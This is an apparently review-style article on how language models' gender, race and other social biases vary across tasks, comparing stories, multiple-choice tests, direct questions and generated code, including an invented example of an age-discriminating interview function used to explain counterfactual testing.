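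Each story prompt came in two versions, with the man and the woman mentioned in opposite orders. Jin and colleagues counted a pair as neutral if the model never specified who was who, or if it followed the order of mention. The bias score is the share of stories that followed the stereotype minus the share that reversed it, leaving out neutral pairs. They tested ten models in English and Korean, using 232 English and 286 Korean templates.

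The models were neutral in 55% to 69% of English pairs and 49% to 61% of Korean ones, and all ten leaned towards stereotypes in both languages. The multiple-choice scores didn't predict which models leaned most. In a regression, the coefficient between the two bias scores was 0.015 in English (p = 0.83) and −0.102 in Korean (p = 0.048). Ranking the models by their published scores gives correlations of about −0.03 in English and −0.72 in Korean. With ten models, a correlation is significant if it is stronger than about 0.65 in either direction. The Korean correlation passes that threshold, and its negative sign means that models with higher bias scores on one test tended to have lower scores on the other.

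| Bias score | English questions | English stories | Korean questions | Korean stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

GPT-4o scored better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the multiple-choice test but wrote more stereotyped stories in both languages. Jin and colleagues observe that, within a family, the more capable models tended to be less biased when answering questions and more biased when writing stories, although the Claude models did not follow this pattern in English. A plausible reason is that capable models have learned to choose "unknown" when a passage doesn't settle the answer, whereas a story prompt has no such option and the model usually has to decide who the characters are.

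The English result is weaker evidence than the Korean one. The ten models' story scores were all between 0.10 and 0.18, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score had a standard deviation of 0.07 across five runs, so their ranking is uncertain. Several of the models also come from the same families.

### Newer models, code and summaries

Later work also suggests that a model's score on one bias test doesn't reliably predict its score on another, but the evidence is inconclusive. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked a set of models with several widely used bias tests and got markedly different rankings. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave three models modified BBQ questions about gender and had them choose an option, give a rating or write freely. When the passage made the answer clear, Llama 8B showed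 significant bias in choices and ratings but almost none in free writing. Gemma 12B showed almost none in either choices or free writing. A format change that affects one model and not another can change how they rank, but three models are too few to test a ranking.

Some benchmarks average scores across several tasks. *McBE* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, combines five tasks into one ranking and compares the result to an overall grade in school exams. An average is useful only if the user's task resembles the mix, and it hides cases where the order of two models changes from one task to another.

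The frontier models of 2026 score almost perfectly on BBQ, a multiple-choice bias test, which leaves little room to rank them. The stories they write can still differ widely. In the stories that Le Jeune and colleagues collected, about 60% of GPT-5.4's protagonists were women, while about 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men. That study covered only stories, and no study appears to have ranked 2026 models by bias both on a standard test and in a different realistic use.

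None of these comparisons between models includes code or document summaries. The closest study, by Ladhak and colleagues in 2023, traced a link between names and nationalities from older pretrained models into summaries of biographies. It tested whether a bias passes from one stage of training to the next, not whether the least biased assistant in one use is also the least biased in another. The language model comparisons above also concern subject identity, so they don't test whether a model that avoids stereotypes in stories writes equally good code for women and men.

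## Does the same model treat the same groups differently when only the task changes?

The size of a disparity tends to change with the task, and sometimes its direction does too. In ChatGPT, harmful gender stereotypes were most common in stories and rare in technical work. But when the prompt is about the groups themselves, models often produce more stereotypes in answer to a direct question than in a story.

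### Swapping names in real ChatGPT requests

Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT subscribers had made up to January 2024 and sorted them into 66 tasks in nine domains, such as travel, law and technology. They then generated new responses to the same requests, changing only the user's name, which was either typically female, such as Ashley, or typically male, such as Andrew. Six of the 66 tasks involve programming, including debugging code and writing Python, and another is summarising text.

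GPT-4o acted as the judge. It read the two responses to a request without knowing which name had received which, and decided whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. Chance alone can produce such pairs, because ChatGPT's responses vary from run to run. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the pairs that reversed a stereotype:

net rate = share of pairs that match a stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

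If ChatGPT answers the ambiguous request for five "ECE" projects with teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the name, then in a quarter of pairs the woman will get teaching projects and the man engineering projects. In another quarter the opposite will happen, so the net rate is zero. If women instead get teaching projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the stereotype appears in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and its reverse in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, a net rate of 20%. This equals the gap between 60% and 40%, so in a simple case like this the net rate is how much more often women get teaching projects than men do.

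The net rate was below 0.1% for random requests but above 2% for stories written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models. Across the 66 tasks, reversed stereotypes in GPT-4o mini's responses were about a tenth as common as matching ones. If the judge's ratings had mostly reflected random variation, the two would have been about equally common.

All the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo had rates below 1% on every task, including summarising and all the programming tasks. The paper charts the rates for individual tasks but doesn't list them, so the only figure it gives for code is an upper limit of 1%, which is loose because it is ten times the limit for random requests.

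A low stereotype rate also doesn't show that women and men get equally good code, because the code women get could crash more often without containing any stereotype. The comparison of response quality is more relevant. GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's responses to 100,000 random requests on nine criteria, including accuracy and completeness. Average ratings differed by less than 0.1% between genders and by at most 0.15% between races, and neither difference was significant. But these averages cover every kind of request, and GPT-4o read any code without running it, so a gap confined to programming could have gone unnoticed.

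### Small differences in style

The differences the judge found in programming help were stylistic. In debugging, it rated the response to the female name as simpler in 51.0% of pairs and the response to the male name as simpler in 49.0%. Responses to male names were more technical, and more likely to include extra steps for checking the code, in just under 51% of pairs.

The same tendency towards simpler language for women appeared in random requests (52.1%), requests for creative prompts (52.2%) and reviews of legal documents (51.8%). It also appeared in code, where the gap was about half as large as in random requests. The evidence is weak, because human raters agreed with the judge about which response was simpler only 58% of the time. Eloundou and colleagues expect people would see even smaller differences. The judge was much more reliable on harmful gender stereotypes, where its ratings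 correlated with average human ratings at 0.86.

The tasks with the most stereotyping differed by group. For gender, stories were the worst. Rates for race were generally lower than for gender, except in travel, where ChatGPT tended to suggest restaurants that matched the apparent ethnicity of the user's name. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced names with short profiles such as "I'm a Muslim. I live in Canada." Religious stereotyping was low except in stories. Mentioning a visual impairment led to more stereotypes in career advice and in creative prompts, which people often write for image generators.

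The way ChatGPT received the name had less effect on which tasks had high rates. Rates were about twice as high when the name came from Memory, which stores facts about a user, as when it came from a profile the user had written, but the two sets of rates correlated at 0.94 across the 66 tasks. The profile reached the model with a note that it was irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain its lower rates.

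Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that people prefer, reduced the stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after this stage on 19 sets of requests. Stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterwards, and they fell in every set, including stories and debugging. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini answered the question "What is 44:4" with a ratio of adults to infants for a user named Melissa and a ratio involving chromosomes for one named Anthony. The finished model answered 11 for both.

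OpenAI added the stereotype measure to its internal evaluations as a result of this work. The published figures cover models from 2024 or earlier and measure only the effect of changing the user's name. Women and men may also make different requests and word them differently, and swapping names can't detect any disparities that result.

### Do direct questions hide bias?

Disparities are much larger when the prompt is about the groups themselves. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 17,243 prompts about nine kinds of identity, including gender, race, caste, religion and social class. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, two small versions of GPT-5.4 and two versions of Grok 4.1. The prompts took seven forms, ranging from explicit ones that openly ask the model to judge between groups to implicit ones whose purpose is less obvious. One explicit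 prompt asks which of two people from different castes should eat with the village elders. An implicit one asks which caste belongs in the blank in "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred".

Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training redirects bias instead of removing it. On their account, models resist stereotypes on explicit probes and reproduce them on implicit ones. The measure behind this claim is:

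stereotype score = stereotyped answers ÷ answered prompts

The scores mostly show the opposite, with more stereotyping on explicit tasks than on implicit ones. Models chose the stereotyped option in 98.0% of the decisions they answered (an explicit task) and produced stereotypes in 81.5% of sentence completions (an implicit task). The paper presents GPT-5.4-mini as its sharpest example, with a gap of 0.43 between the two tasks, but this model scored higher on decisions (1.00) than on completions (0.57). The paper's average for explicit probes is higher than its average for implicit probes for four of the seven models.

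| Probe | Type | Lowest and highest model | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a group for a role or resource | Explicit | 0.91–1.00 | 0.99 |
| Say which of two sentences is more plausible | Explicit | 0.16–0.82 | 0.54 |
| Write a longer text comparing two groups | Partly explicit | 0.32–0.98 | 0.61 |
| Complete a sentence about a group | Implicit | 0.57–0.99 | 0.90 |
| Fill in a blank with a group | Implicit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99 |
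| Pick one of three continuations | Implicit | 0.15–0.38 | 0.25 |
| Assign two people to two roles | Implicit | 0.07–0.98 | 0.63 |

The table's averages weight each model equally. The 81.5% for sentence completions pools all the answers, and it is lower than the table's 0.90 because GPT-5.4-mini, which had the lowest score, supplied about 30% of those answers.

Whether a probe is explicit barely predicts its score. The implicit probes include the lowest average and one of the two highest. Format probably matters more. Kumar and colleagues treat 0.5 as neutral for every probe, but that fits only a choice between two groups. A model picking at random among three continuations, only one of them stereotyped, would score about 0.33, and one filling a blank from a list of four groups would score about 0.25. For sentence completions, a judge model marks whether a stereotype is present, so no particular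 score means neutral. The judge was GPT-5.4-mini, which also graded its own completions and had the lowest score on that task.

### What happens when refusals don't count

The stereotype score excludes prompts that a model refuses to answer. A model that refuses 90 of 100 decision prompts and gives stereotyped answers to the other ten scores 1.0, the worst possible result. A model that answers all 100 prompts and gives 60 stereotyped answers gets a better score, 0.6, even though it gave six times as many stereotyped answers.

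Dividing by all the prompts changes how the tasks compare. The following figures for three models assume that each model received all 2,478 decision prompts and all 3,767 sentence completions.

| | Score on decisions | Score on completions | Stereotypes per 100 decision prompts | Stereotypes per 100 completion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 38 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.00 | 0.57 | 50 | 56 |
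| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.00 | 0.92 | 55 | 88 |

All three models score higher on decisions but produced more stereotypes per prompt in sentence completions. The two columns on the right indicate how often a chatbot's users will see a stereotype. Whether the model favours one group when it does make a choice is measured by the two scores, though even these can mislead. A model may answer only the decisions that seem harmless, so the two tasks would cover different kinds of prompts.

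The headline is therefore partly right. Models decline many explicit questions about groups, which lowers the number of stereotypes they produce, but they don't avoid stereotypes when they do make a decision. Refusals can't account for all the missing answers. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of decision prompts, but only about half of the prompts have a scored answer. The two versions of Grok 4.1 refused at most 5.6%, yet only 366 and 402 of their decisions have scores. GPT-OSS-120B has only 136 scored decisions. Some of the missing responses may have been off-topic, since the score excludes those too.

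Refusal rates also vary within a single task. Models refused 13.6% of fill-in-the-blank prompts about race when the description was negative and 3.4% when it was positive. For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. A study that used only negative descriptions would therefore make the models look more cautious than a study that used only positive ones.

The models' ranking was more stable across tasks than in the study by Lum and colleagues, where the average rank correlation between a short test and realistic writing tasks was only 0.12. Nearly every model scored close to 1 on decisions and blanks, so there is little difference to rank on those two tasks. Among the other five tasks, rank correlations calculated from the published scores range from 0.32 to 0.93 across the ten pairs and average about 0.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the two GPT-5.4 models had the three lowest scores on four of these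 five tasks.

The ranking seems to persist, but missing answers could partly explain this. The same three models had between 2,660 and 3,695 scored sentence completions, while the other four had between 400 and 611, so the two sets of models may have been scored on different mixes of prompts. The order was different on the plausibility task, where every model had at least 2,900 scored answers. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-lowest score and GPT-5.4-mini the third-highest.

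### Occupations in English, French and Chinese

A direct question that the model cannot refuse avoids missing answers. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences such as "Lawyer is [MASK]" and made them fill the blank from a fixed list of gendered words, such as "male" and "woman". They also asked the models for stories and news reports about the same 18 occupations and recorded the main character's gender. They aimed for 50 outputs for each combination of model, language, task and occupation, and collected 89,253.

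Like Lum and colleagues, they computed a stereotype score, the share of outputs that match an occupation's stereotype minus the share that contradict it. A second score, balance, is the share of women minus the share of men.

In English, stereotype scores were between 0.5 and 0.8 on the direct question, between 0.1 and 0.4 in stories and about 0 in news reports. One would expect the opposite pattern if direct questions hid bias. In the news reports, women outnumbered men by more than 60 percentage points (a balance above 0.6), but the stereotype score was near zero because the models wrote about women in stereotypically male and female occupations alike.

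In Chinese, by contrast, scores on all three tasks fell in much the same range, from about 0.2 to 0.7. In French, the tasks differed mainly in gender balance, with far more men than women in stories but a lean towards women in direct questions and news reports. The same models' gender skew can therefore reverse between two tasks in one language and change little between them in another. French words for occupations often have a grammatical gender, so the prompt may have suggested one.

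Feng and colleagues tested the interaction between language and task instead of comparing separate significance tests. The interaction accounted for about 28% of the variation in stereotype scores and about 50% of the variation in balance, after setting aside the other factors in their model. The classifier couldn't identify the main character's gender in some news reports. Keeping these characters in the denominator pulled both scores towards zero, but the interaction remained when the researchers excluded them.

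Counting women and men also doesn't show how a story portrays them. In one pair of stories about future lawyers, Lila turns her treehouse into a courtroom to try her little brother for stealing cookies, while Leo runs a mock trial at his school's career day. Both children play a lawyer, but only Leo does so in public. The pair is one example and doesn't establish how common this contrast is.

### Small changes of wording

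A direct question differs from a story in both wording and task, and wording alone can shift a gender score. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) showed this with six open models and four formats: free continuation, word association, multiple choice and filling in a sentence. The prompts described people by physical attributes, such as long hair or a moustache, and the study measured how likely each model was to use "he", "she" or "they".

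They changed two features of the prompts. Some mentioned gender, for instance by asking for "the gendered pronoun" that comes to mind instead of "the word". Some gave an explicit instruction, while others were unfinished sentences for the model to continue. The shift between two versions of a prompt is half the sum of the changes in the three probabilities:

shift = ½ × (change in "he" + change in "she" + change in "they"), ignoring signs

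The shift is the share of probability that moves from one pronoun to another. For example, it is 0.4 if "he" falls from 60% to 20%, "they" rises from 10% to 50% and "she" stays at 30%. The average shift was about 0.5 for most models. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction, though Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. "He" consistently became less likely and "they" more likely. Only 1.5% of the continuations with "they" went on to specify a gender, so the move to "they" rarely just postponed that choice.

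Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts from two existing bias tests. The bias scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed direction. The shifts were larger when they counted the pronouns a model chose than when they compared the pronouns' probabilities, possibly because a small change in probability can change which pronoun the model chooses.

This finding differs from the English results from Feng and colleagues, in which a direct question about gender produced more stereotypes than a story did, possibly because their list contained only gendered words and the models couldn't choose "they". A task that offers a neutral answer, as BBQ does with "unknown", can make a model look less biased than one that forces a choice.

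### One proposition in three forms

*Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (Zhou, 2026) has the closest match of content across tasks. It turns each of 29 propositions about gender, region or occupation into three tasks, all with answers from 1 to 5. In Form A, the model estimates how widely people in society hold a view. In Form B, the proposition is placed in a high-stakes decision, such as whether to hire an applicant, and the model makes a recommendation. In Form C, the model rates the association itself. The main comparison covers five leading models: two versions of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, MiMo V2.5 and GPT-5.5, the only one that isn't Chinese.

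Zhou estimated an identity effect of +0.801 for Form A, then directly tested how much the effect changed in each of the other two forms. Adding each change to +0.801 gives the implied effect for that form.

| Form | Difference from Form A | Standard error of the difference | Implied identity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: estimate what society thinks | – | – | +0.801 |
| B: make a high-stakes decision | −0.854 | 0.107 | −0.053 |
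| C: rate an association | −0.517 | 0.100 | +0.284 |

Both differences are at least five times their standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain them. In Form C the effect is about a third as large. In Form B it practically disappears, though showing that it is absent would take more data. In a separate check on Form B, Zhou estimated a difference of −0.125, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.301 to +0.051. The result narrowly failed an equivalence test that required the whole interval to lie between −0.3 and +0.3.

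A larger set of prompts gave similar results. All five models showed clear identity effects on 73 questions about what society thinks. Zhou tested 11 models on 56 decisions about hiring, credit and renting. The confidence interval for the average effect excluded zero only for Kimi K3, where the effect was small and negative (−0.089).

Zhou warns that the three forms may not measure the same thing. If they did, propositions with a large effect in one form should tend to have a large effect in the others. But none of the 13 correlations Zhou could calculate was stronger than 0.28, which was below the threshold set before the study. Zhou therefore treats the results as differences between outputs and doesn't claim that one underlying bias grows or shrinks.

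The comparison between Forms A and C is cleaner because their wording is identical apart from the question. All the raters agreed that these forms kept the same proposition. Form B had to add a role, qualifications and limited resources. Of the first two raters, one said it still expressed the same proposition in 56 of 58 comparisons and the other in only 15. When four more raters judged the comparisons after a calibration exercise, the majority said no in 38. The drop to nearly zero in decisions could therefore come from the added details as well as from the task.

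Another problem with Form A is that a model that reports that many people hold a prejudice may be right about those people. If a model has learned about a stereotype but doesn't act on it, we would expect a large effect in Form A and none in Form B. Zhou points out, though, that these data can't show what happens inside the models.

The size of the task effect also depended on style. When Zhou rewrote propositions in the ironic tone common on Chinese social media, in which a writer mocks a view by pretending to endorse it, ratings rose more in Forms B and C than in Form A, by 0.577 for decisions and 1.121 for associations.

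Results can differ sharply even between two decision tasks. The models that Kumar and colleagues tested followed the stereotype in 98% of the decisions they answered, while those that Zhou tested showed almost no identity effect. The two studies used different models and groups, but their tasks also differed. A typical prompt from Kumar and colleagues names two groups, gives no information about either person's merits and requires a one-word choice, so a model that answers has little basis for its choice except the group. Zhou's prompts ask for a rating and include qualifications, which give the model other grounds for its answer.

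## Does generated code discriminate when the program is about people?

Models often write discriminatory code when researchers ask for a function that judges people and list sex or age among the available inputs. Many of the resulting functions treat two people differently when they differ only in that attribute. It is less clear whether this bias carries over from text, because almost none of the studies included a matching text task. These studies concern the identity of the people a program processes, whereas *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) deals with the identity of the programmer.

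### Comments written by Codex

The first comparison of text and code involved Codex, an OpenAI model whose descendants ran the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. OpenAI made Codex by further training text models from the GPT-3 family on Python code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) asked whether this training would make Codex's comments, the notes that explain a program to human readers, less prejudiced than GPT-3's text.

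One hypothesis was that training on code might reduce the prejudice, because programmers' comments are usually more neutral than text on the internet. The other was that a model might write comments mainly from what it had learned as a text model, in which case Codex and GPT-3 would differ little.

Co-occurrence tests prompt a model to describe a group and count the words that appear near the group's name. In these tests, Codex's comments showed similar biases to GPT-3's text across gender, race and religion, though the comments were less varied. Both models used "terrorist" and "violent" more often with Islam than with other groups.

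Chen and colleagues gave no figures for this comparison. Word counts also ignore context, so a comment that rejects a stereotype can count the same as one that repeats it. The prompts explicitly asked about groups, whereas people ordinarily gave Codex more precise and neutral prompts. The researchers therefore tentatively expected Codex to cause less harm than GPT-3 on average, but about as much in the worst case.

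Comments don't affect what a program does, so the researchers tested the code itself by giving Codex openings such as `def race(x):`. Codex often wrote code that sorted people into a few mutually exclusive categories, in some cases only "white", "black" and "none". The researchers warned that such prompts are "often leading in their own right", an objection that also applies to much of the later research.

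### Running a program on two people

To test whether a program discriminates, researchers run it on two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as age, and check whether the result changes. The following invented function decides whether a job applicant gets an interview:

```python
def interview(age, has_degree, years_experience):
    score = 0
    if years_experience >= 3:
        score += 2
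    if has_degree:
        score += 1
    if 30 <= age <= 50:
        score += 1
    return score >= 3
```

A 40-year-old with five years' experience and no degree scores 3 and gets an interview. A 55-year-old with the same record scores 2 and doesn't, so the function discriminates by age. If both had a degree, they would score 4 and 3, and both would get an interview. A test that used only graduates would miss the problem, and so would a test that compared only 35-year-olds with 45-year-olds.

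Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, tested generated programs for bias by collecting the values that appeared in them and trying every combination. When they checked one model's code by hand, they found that the tests had caught 141 of 153 biases with no false positives. Some of the missed functions treated people over 65 differently, but no test case included anyone that old.

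This is a counterfactual test, but it changes the program's input instead of the model's prompt. Programs like this one give the same answer every time, so a single changed result proves that the program treats the two people differently. The model, however, can write a fair function on one run and a biased one on the next, so Huang and colleagues calculated three numbers:

code bias score = biased functions ÷ all functions

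union score = prompts with at least one biased function in five runs ÷ all prompts

intersection score = prompts with five biased functions in five runs ÷ all prompts

For gender, GPT-4 had a code bias score of 39%, a union score of 75% and an intersection score of 10%. If every prompt had carried the same 39% risk, the union score would have been about 91% and the intersection score about 1%. The risk therefore varied a lot between prompts, and some led to gender bias nearly every time.

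Research groups use the name "code bias score" for different measures, so scores from different groups can't be compared. *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already used it for the share of programs that a trained classifier labels as biased without running them.

### From "disgusting people" to job applicants

Liu and colleagues showed models two harmless functions, one that finds bad cars and one that finds delicious apples, followed by the first line of a third, `find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity)`. InCoder completed it with code that selects people whose ethnicity is "Hispanic". A classifier labelled 82.6% of Codex's programs as biased, compared with 9.4% for the smallest CodeGen model.

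Scores rose with model size, perhaps partly because more capable models are better at continuing the pattern that the first two functions set. Codex also scored about as high when the adjective was positive (82.4%) as when it was negative (80% to 82%), so the score may mainly measure how often a model names a group when the prompt calls for one. The method is also less useful now because newer models usually refuse such prompts, according to *FairCode* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

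Huang and colleagues used more realistic requests. In 334 prompts, they asked models for functions about income, employment or health insurance, and gave them a list of attributes to choose from, some of them protected. The share of functions biased by gender ranged from 13.47% for Google's PaLM 2 CodeChat to 49.10% for Claude Instant. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest share biased by age, at 52.10%. No model had a share above 3% for race.

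Huang and colleagues also counted education and occupation as protected attributes, although an employer often has good reason to consider them. Their overall scores therefore include some functions that many people would call fair. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score for gender also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 26% to 45% across five versions with the same meaning.

### Newer tests

*Bias Unveiled* (Ling, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Solar, a test built from 343 tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for a licence or a university award. Each prompt defines a person with a list of attributes and describes the task in neutral language. Solar doesn't treat a demographic attribute as protected if the task gives a reason to use it. When asked for a function that selects people suitable for journalism, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one that accepted people who had studied journalism unless they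 were transgender.

Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, extended the study and repeated it at lower (less random) temperatures.

| Share of programs with any bias | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.2 | Racial group favoured most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6% | 69.1% | Black |
| Codechat-bison (Google) | 40.1% | 19.4% | White |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3% | 38.6% | Hispanic and Asian |
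| CodeLlama 70B | 28.3% | 65.2% | Asian |

CodeLlama had the lowest score at temperature 1.0 and the second-highest at 0.2. Temperature can therefore change the ranking on the same 343 tasks, so a comparison between rankings in code and in stories would have to control for it. The models also favoured different racial groups, so a result for one model is weak evidence of the direction of bias in another.

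Du and colleagues later expanded their benchmark and renamed it. In *FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), each of 11 models sees a fair function that scores candidates and then writes a similar one for job applicants, college applicants or patients. The attributes on offer include sensitive ones. The benchmark combines two measures:

FairScore = R + E − R × E

R is the share of responses that leave out the sensitive attribute, and E is how evenly the remaining responses treat the groups, from 0 to 1. A model that leaves the attribute out half the time and has an E of 0.8 scores 0.9. GPT-4o scored 0.86. Bias by gender and race was less obvious than bias by age in hiring or by parents' income and education in college admissions. Most models favoured college applicants whose parents were rich or had PhDs.

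The models also wrote unit tests, which are example inputs for checking a program. Given a function that scores HIV risk from symptoms, for instance, a model had to make up a high-risk patient, including their race and gender, and models frequently chose a Black man. This is more like writing a story than writing a rule, because the model has to invent a person.

Nine of the 11 models scored lower on unit tests than on functions, including GPT-4o, which scored 0.75. This fits the idea that models show more bias when they have more to invent, but the two tasks also covered different topics. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.40, below the roughly 0.62 needed for significance with 11 models, so it isn't clear whether the ranking persists even between two coding tasks.

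Chen, Tang and Storer tested GPT-4o and Gemini in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (June 2026). They had each model write 100 functions per setting to predict credit risk, income or reoffending, and ran the functions on real records. They counted a function as biased only if changing the protected attribute changed the result for more than about 10% of people. By this rule, the invented interview function would not count as biased if only 5% of applicants had the experience but no degree.

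When the models could choose which attributes to use, sex affected the results of 21% of GPT-4o's credit functions, 78% of its income functions and 74% of its reoffending functions. Gemini's figures were similar (32%, 84% and 69%). Race affected the results of 7% of GPT-4o's reoffending functions and 20% of Gemini's, but none of either model's income functions.

### Do the prompts invite discrimination?

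A programmer who lists "sex" among the inputs seems to be asking the model to use it. Chen, Tang and Storer's results partly support this objection, because GPT-4o's functions varied greatly with the instructions.

| GPT-4o functions counted as biased | Use all attributes | Choose from the list | First say what is needed, then choose | Told which attribute is protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, credit risk | 62% | 21% | 1% | 0% |
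| Sex, income | – | 78% | 36% | 0% |
| Age, income | – | 99% | 93% | 0% |
| Sex, reoffending | – | 74% | 58% | 0% |
| Race, reoffending | – | 7% | 80% | 0% |

About two thirds of the sex bias in credit functions comes from an instruction to use every attribute, so a study that gave only this instruction would mostly measure whether the model follows instructions. But the model still often used sex and age when it was free to leave them out. It never used an attribute that the prompt identified as protected, so it can write the function without protected attributes. Asking the model to plan first reduced sex bias but greatly increased racial bias in predictions of reoffending.

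Models select from the attributes they are given rather than copying the whole list. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant attributes, such as a person's favourite colour. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote machine-learning programs, it used 89.1% of the sensitive attributes and only 11.0% of the irrelevant ones.

A stronger version of the objection is that the model keeps any attribute that improves the prediction. Women earn less than men on average, so a function that guesses income can be more accurate if it uses sex. The task then provides a reason to treat men and women differently, and whether the function is unfair depends on how people use the guess. This may explain many of the biased income functions, but not the function that excludes transgender people from journalism.

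The prompts therefore affect how often bias appears, but they don't create all of it. The percentages are best read as the risk of bias when a programmer supplies protected attributes and says nothing about fairness. No study here sampled the requests programmers actually make, so the percentages don't estimate how often generated code discriminates in general.

### Can models remove the bias?

Language models can remove most of the bias that tests detect in their code if they are given the test results. Huang and colleagues found some bias in 59.88% of GPT-4's functions. Asking it to avoid bias reduced this to 36.23%. When they gave it the test results and told it to think through which attributes could cause bias, the share fell to 4.79%. The test results probably help because models are bad at spotting bias themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised only 19% of its own age-biased functions.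 On Solar, three rounds of test feedback reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias score from 60.58% to 8.77%.

However, the same tests provided the feedback and measured the improvement, so a model could succeed by fixing only what those tests detect. Rabbi and colleagues avoided this problem by using AI agents that review and rewrite code without seeing any test results. These agents reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias by 65.1%.

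The evidence on whether reasoning reduces bias is mixed. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to think step by step and consider fairness raised its Solar bias score to 72.65%. But in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave FairCoder's function tasks to nine models and found that, on average, the share of biased programs fell from 64% to 40% when the models reasoned before writing code.

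Most of that reduction came from four models whose code quality fell by more than a fifth. Their average share of biased programs dropped from 68% to 21%, while the average for the other five fell only from 61% to 56%. Sun and colleagues measured bias by looking for rules that add or subtract points for a group, so a badly written program could score well because it contained few rules of any kind. One model warned against bias in its reasoning but still wrote a function that gave extra points to men and to applicants from racial minorities.

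### Does the bias carry over from text?

These studies can't answer that question, because none of those that test a program's decisions also tested the same models on a matching text task. They do show that bias isn't confined to open-ended text. But a score of 39% for gender in GPT-4's functions can't be compared with a difference of a few agency words in a bedtime story. The prompts also differ, since a story prompt doesn't list protected attributes for the model to use.

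Zhou's results don't settle the question either. Models showed almost no identity effect in recommendations about hiring, credit and renting, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini often wrote functions whose result depended on sex. But Zhou used mostly Chinese models, with Chinese prompts about different groups.

Researchers could compare the two tasks more fairly by having one model decide a set of applicant records in words, then having it write a function to make the same decisions and running that function on the same records. They could then count how many decisions change in each task when only the applicant's sex changes.

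The closest existing comparison, by Bui and colleagues, is between two kinds of code. They gave ten language models the same prediction tasks and attributes, but asked for either explicit if-then rules or a program that trains a machine-learning model. Sensitive attributes appeared in about 59% of the rule-based programs and about 88% of the machine-learning ones. One possible reason is that a language model writing rules has to spell out that a certain race gets fewer points, whereas in a machine-learning program it only has to list race as an input.

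The difference may be smaller in practice, because Bui and colleagues counted programs that used an attribute without testing whether changing the attribute changed the result. A trained model can take race as an input but learn to give it almost no weight. Still, how often a disparity appears can evidently depend on the kind of program as well as on the model, so a single code benchmark is a poor guide to code in general.

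## Does a programmer's identity change the code in ordinary programming tasks?

When a model is told who the programmer is, it often addresses them differently and sometimes changes the style of its code, but there is little consistent effect on whether the code works. Dialect is the clearest exception, because most models solve slightly fewer coding problems when the request is in African American Vernacular English. The tasks in this research have no social content. A typical task is to write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold, and the programmer's gender or nationality is no reason to write it differently.

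The question goes back at least to *Bias Runs Deep*, a 2023 study of assigned personas. According to *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, the study gave four models 19 personas that varied in race, gender, religion, disability or political affiliation. It tested the models on 24 sets of reasoning problems, including one set of Python exercises. In ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of the personas produced measurable bias. That figure covers all 24 sets, so it doesn't show how much the personas affected the Python exercises.

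### Eighteen descriptions of a developer

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* varied the user's identity instead. Its prompts described the developer the model was assisting. The 18 descriptions combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders (woman, man and non-binary) and two levels of experience (one year and seven years). A neutral prompt left the description out. The researchers ran all 19 prompts on 1,055 programming-competition problems with two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download.

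About 65% of Gemini's responses included a culturally specific greeting such as "Olá" or "Namaste", and about a third contained at least four words in the developer's presumed native language, although the prompts were in English. GPT-OSS's responses almost never included a greeting. Its reasoning, the working that a model writes before it answers, mentioned the developer's nationality 70% of the time, but its final responses did so only 17% of the time. In both models, such references became rarer as the problems got harder.

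These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The researchers tried five ways of putting the description into the prompt and, to have something to study, chose the one that produced the most references to identity. The rates therefore don't estimate how often a coding assistant with a stored user profile would behave this way.

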